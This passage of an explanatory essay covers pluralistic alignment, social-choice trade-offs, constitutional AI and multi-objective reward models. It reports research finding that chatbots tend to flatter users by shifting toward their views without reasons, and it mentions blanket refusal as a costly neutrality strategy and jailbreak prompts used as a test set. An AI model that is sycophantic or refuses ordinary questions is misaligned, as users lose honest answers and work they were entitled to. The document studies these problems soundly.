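- People's rankings may follow a pattern. If answers run from cautious to bold and each user prefers answers closer to her own favourite, majority voting does not go round in circles.
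- The group may not need a complete ranking. Where majorities do go round in circles, Nash learning mixes the answers instead of picking one.
- Users may not need the same answer. If a chatbot can give each person the answer she wants, no collective choice between them is necessary.

### Giving different people different answers

The last of these ideas is one part of *pluralistic alignment*, which means designing AI systems to respect many people's differing values instead of one averaged set. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes three forms that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. An *Overton* system presents the range of reasonable answers. A *steerable* system adapts to the values that a user or group chooses. A *distributional* system gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

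In the 60/40 example, steering works best and matching the population works rather badly.

| What the chatbot does | Majority gets | Minority gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always gives B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Gives A 60% of the time and B 40% | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| Gives each user their favourite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this case, matching the population has the same effect as picking one user at random and giving everyone that person's favourite answer. Economists call this *random dictatorship*, and it is a central example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which studies rules that give people no reason to lie. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite, because the system will follow what they report if it picks them. The drawback here is that the minority gets the useless answer most of the time.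 Matching a population makes more sense when the aim is to show what people think, as in a simulated opinion survey.

Steering can give each user different essay feedback, but it cannot help when everyone has to live with one result, such as a town's rebuilt junction. It can also go wrong in private conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers have trained chatbots to be agreeable, so a chatbot may repeat each user's own opinion. It would then seem to represent every view across all its users, though each user would hear only her own. The researchers want chatbots to admit the limits of a view, point out when other reasonable views conflict with it, and change position only when someone offers a reason.

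They tested this by pressing two models on disputed questions of value, in 198 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Both models tended to move towards the user's view, and they scored poorly on whether their changes of position were based on reasons. The test was small, and both models are now old. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and people with different values may disagree about that.

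Showing a range of answers leaves the choice with the user, but it takes more of her time, and somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, report that Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested ways to make chatbots politically neutral, using nine models and 7,314 political questions. Refusing to answer scored 100 per cent for safety but did badly on usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views did well on fairness but could give people too much to read. Developers aiming for neutrality therefore still had to trade one value against another.

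### Written principles and several objectives

Developers can also state the values they want in words. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. These are easier to examine than scores inside a reward model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write such a list by proposing principles and voting on them. But voting on principles raises the same problems as voting on answers. The principles can also conflict when the model applies them. For example, telling a chatbot to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when a helpful answer could cause harm.

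A 2023 experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what can happen when developers combine these aims without saying how to weigh them. The researchers trained reward models on choices of the more helpful answer, choices of the less harmful answer, or both. They then tested the models on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Trained on | Preferred the harmful answer | Correctly picked the more helpful answer |
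|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a penalty for disagreement | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only for harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer. They then judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its spread, so an answer that was excellent by one aim and terrible by the other did badly. This nearly halved the rate of harmful choices with little loss of helpfulness. But the researchers had to choose how far down the spread to look, which helped determine how much harmlessness counted.

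Dai and Xiao would keep several objectives and give up on satisfying all of them perfectly. Their main example is fairness. Suppose a bank's program flags loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group of 100 people, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. In each group, the program catches 80 per cent of the people who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default. It must then wrongly flag 10 of the 50 reliable people in the first group, or 20 per cent, but only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. The program cannot make all three percentages equal across the groups unless the groups default at the same rate or its predictions are perfect.

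Dai and Xiao argue that each measure expresses what some people mean by fairness, so dropping one would leave those people out. They also cite tests on 18 real datasets. When researchers allowed small differences between groups, they found many models that came close to satisfying conflicting measures at the same time. Keeping several objectives can therefore help people find compromises they would miss with a single score. But when two acceptable models remain, the bank still has to pick one.

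### Whether these methods only postpone the weighing

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes this objection to pluralistic methods in general. He accepts that a system can represent several values without reducing them to one, for example by keeping every option that no other option beats on all of them. But to act, it has to choose one of those options, and Spizzirri thinks it can do so only by weighting the values, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a human each time. If the values have no common scale, no weighting is correct, and a human cannot make millions of decisions a day. He thinks written principles have the same problem, and that it may be harder to notice there because the weights end up inside the network, where even its designers cannot see them.

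Spizzirri considers the reply that people could state *meta-preferences* about how to resolve conflicts, for example that safety should come before convenience, but he answers that people disagree about these too. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, complains that many systems with several moral theories end up applying just one to each decision. He proposes a system that considers reasons from many moral views together, looks for facts it has missed and then weighs the reasons in context. This could stop a system from acting on a misunderstanding of the case, but Spizzirri could ask where the weights in each context come from.

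Spizzirri is right that none of these methods makes the weighing unnecessary. The best reply is that postponing it can still be worthwhile, because the delay can change who does the weighing and what they know. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom, and what is sacrificed to align it. He thinks institutions have to keep answering these questions, and that the people a system affects should be able to challenge the answers.

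If a city used AI to moderate its online forum, for example, the developers could supply a system with stricter and more permissive settings, and the elected council could choose one after seeing which real posts each setting removed. Residents could appeal, and the council could change the setting a year later. The council would still be trading free expression against safety without a common scale, as legislatures routinely do, but residents would know who had made the choice and could vote them out. If the developers had instead fixed the balance between these values during training, residents might never learn that anyone had made a choice.

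The reply also draws on Spizzirri's own argument, which objects only to statements of values that are *closed*, meaning that they no longer change in response to what the system does. A council that revised its settings once a year would not satisfy him, because the system would pursue a fixed target between revisions. He wants AI systems whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, though he admits that nobody knows whether this is possible. A yearly review may be enough for a forum moderator that people can watch and correct, and Spizzirri himself allows fixed targets for limited tools under outside supervision. His objection is stronger against systems that act on their own in situations nobody foresaw.

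People may still have little say in the weighing when an institution does it. Mushkani distinguishes a system that produces diverse answers from one whose categories and voting rules people can contest. For instance, residents might be able to appeal the removal of a post but not to challenge the definition of "harmful".

The institution also needs a system that will apply its decision consistently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas. In one, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site finds a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers described each dilemma in five different wordings, at five levels of seriousness, and ran each version 100 times. They checked whether a model made the same choice when only the wording changed, and whether its choices moved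 in one direction as the dilemma became more serious. They did not mark either choice as wrong.

They also added information that made every party prefer the same option and gave the agent permission to take it. Choosing that option requires no weighing, so it is a minimum standard that people with very different values could accept.

No model behaved consistently across all three dilemmas. In the worst case, rewording a dilemma changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. The scenarios were scripted and offered only two choices, and the researchers picked ones where either choice was defensible, so models may well be steadier on easier questions. But a council that told such an agent how to weigh a leak against a legal delay could not assume the agent would follow the instruction, and would first need to test it on many descriptions of the same leak.
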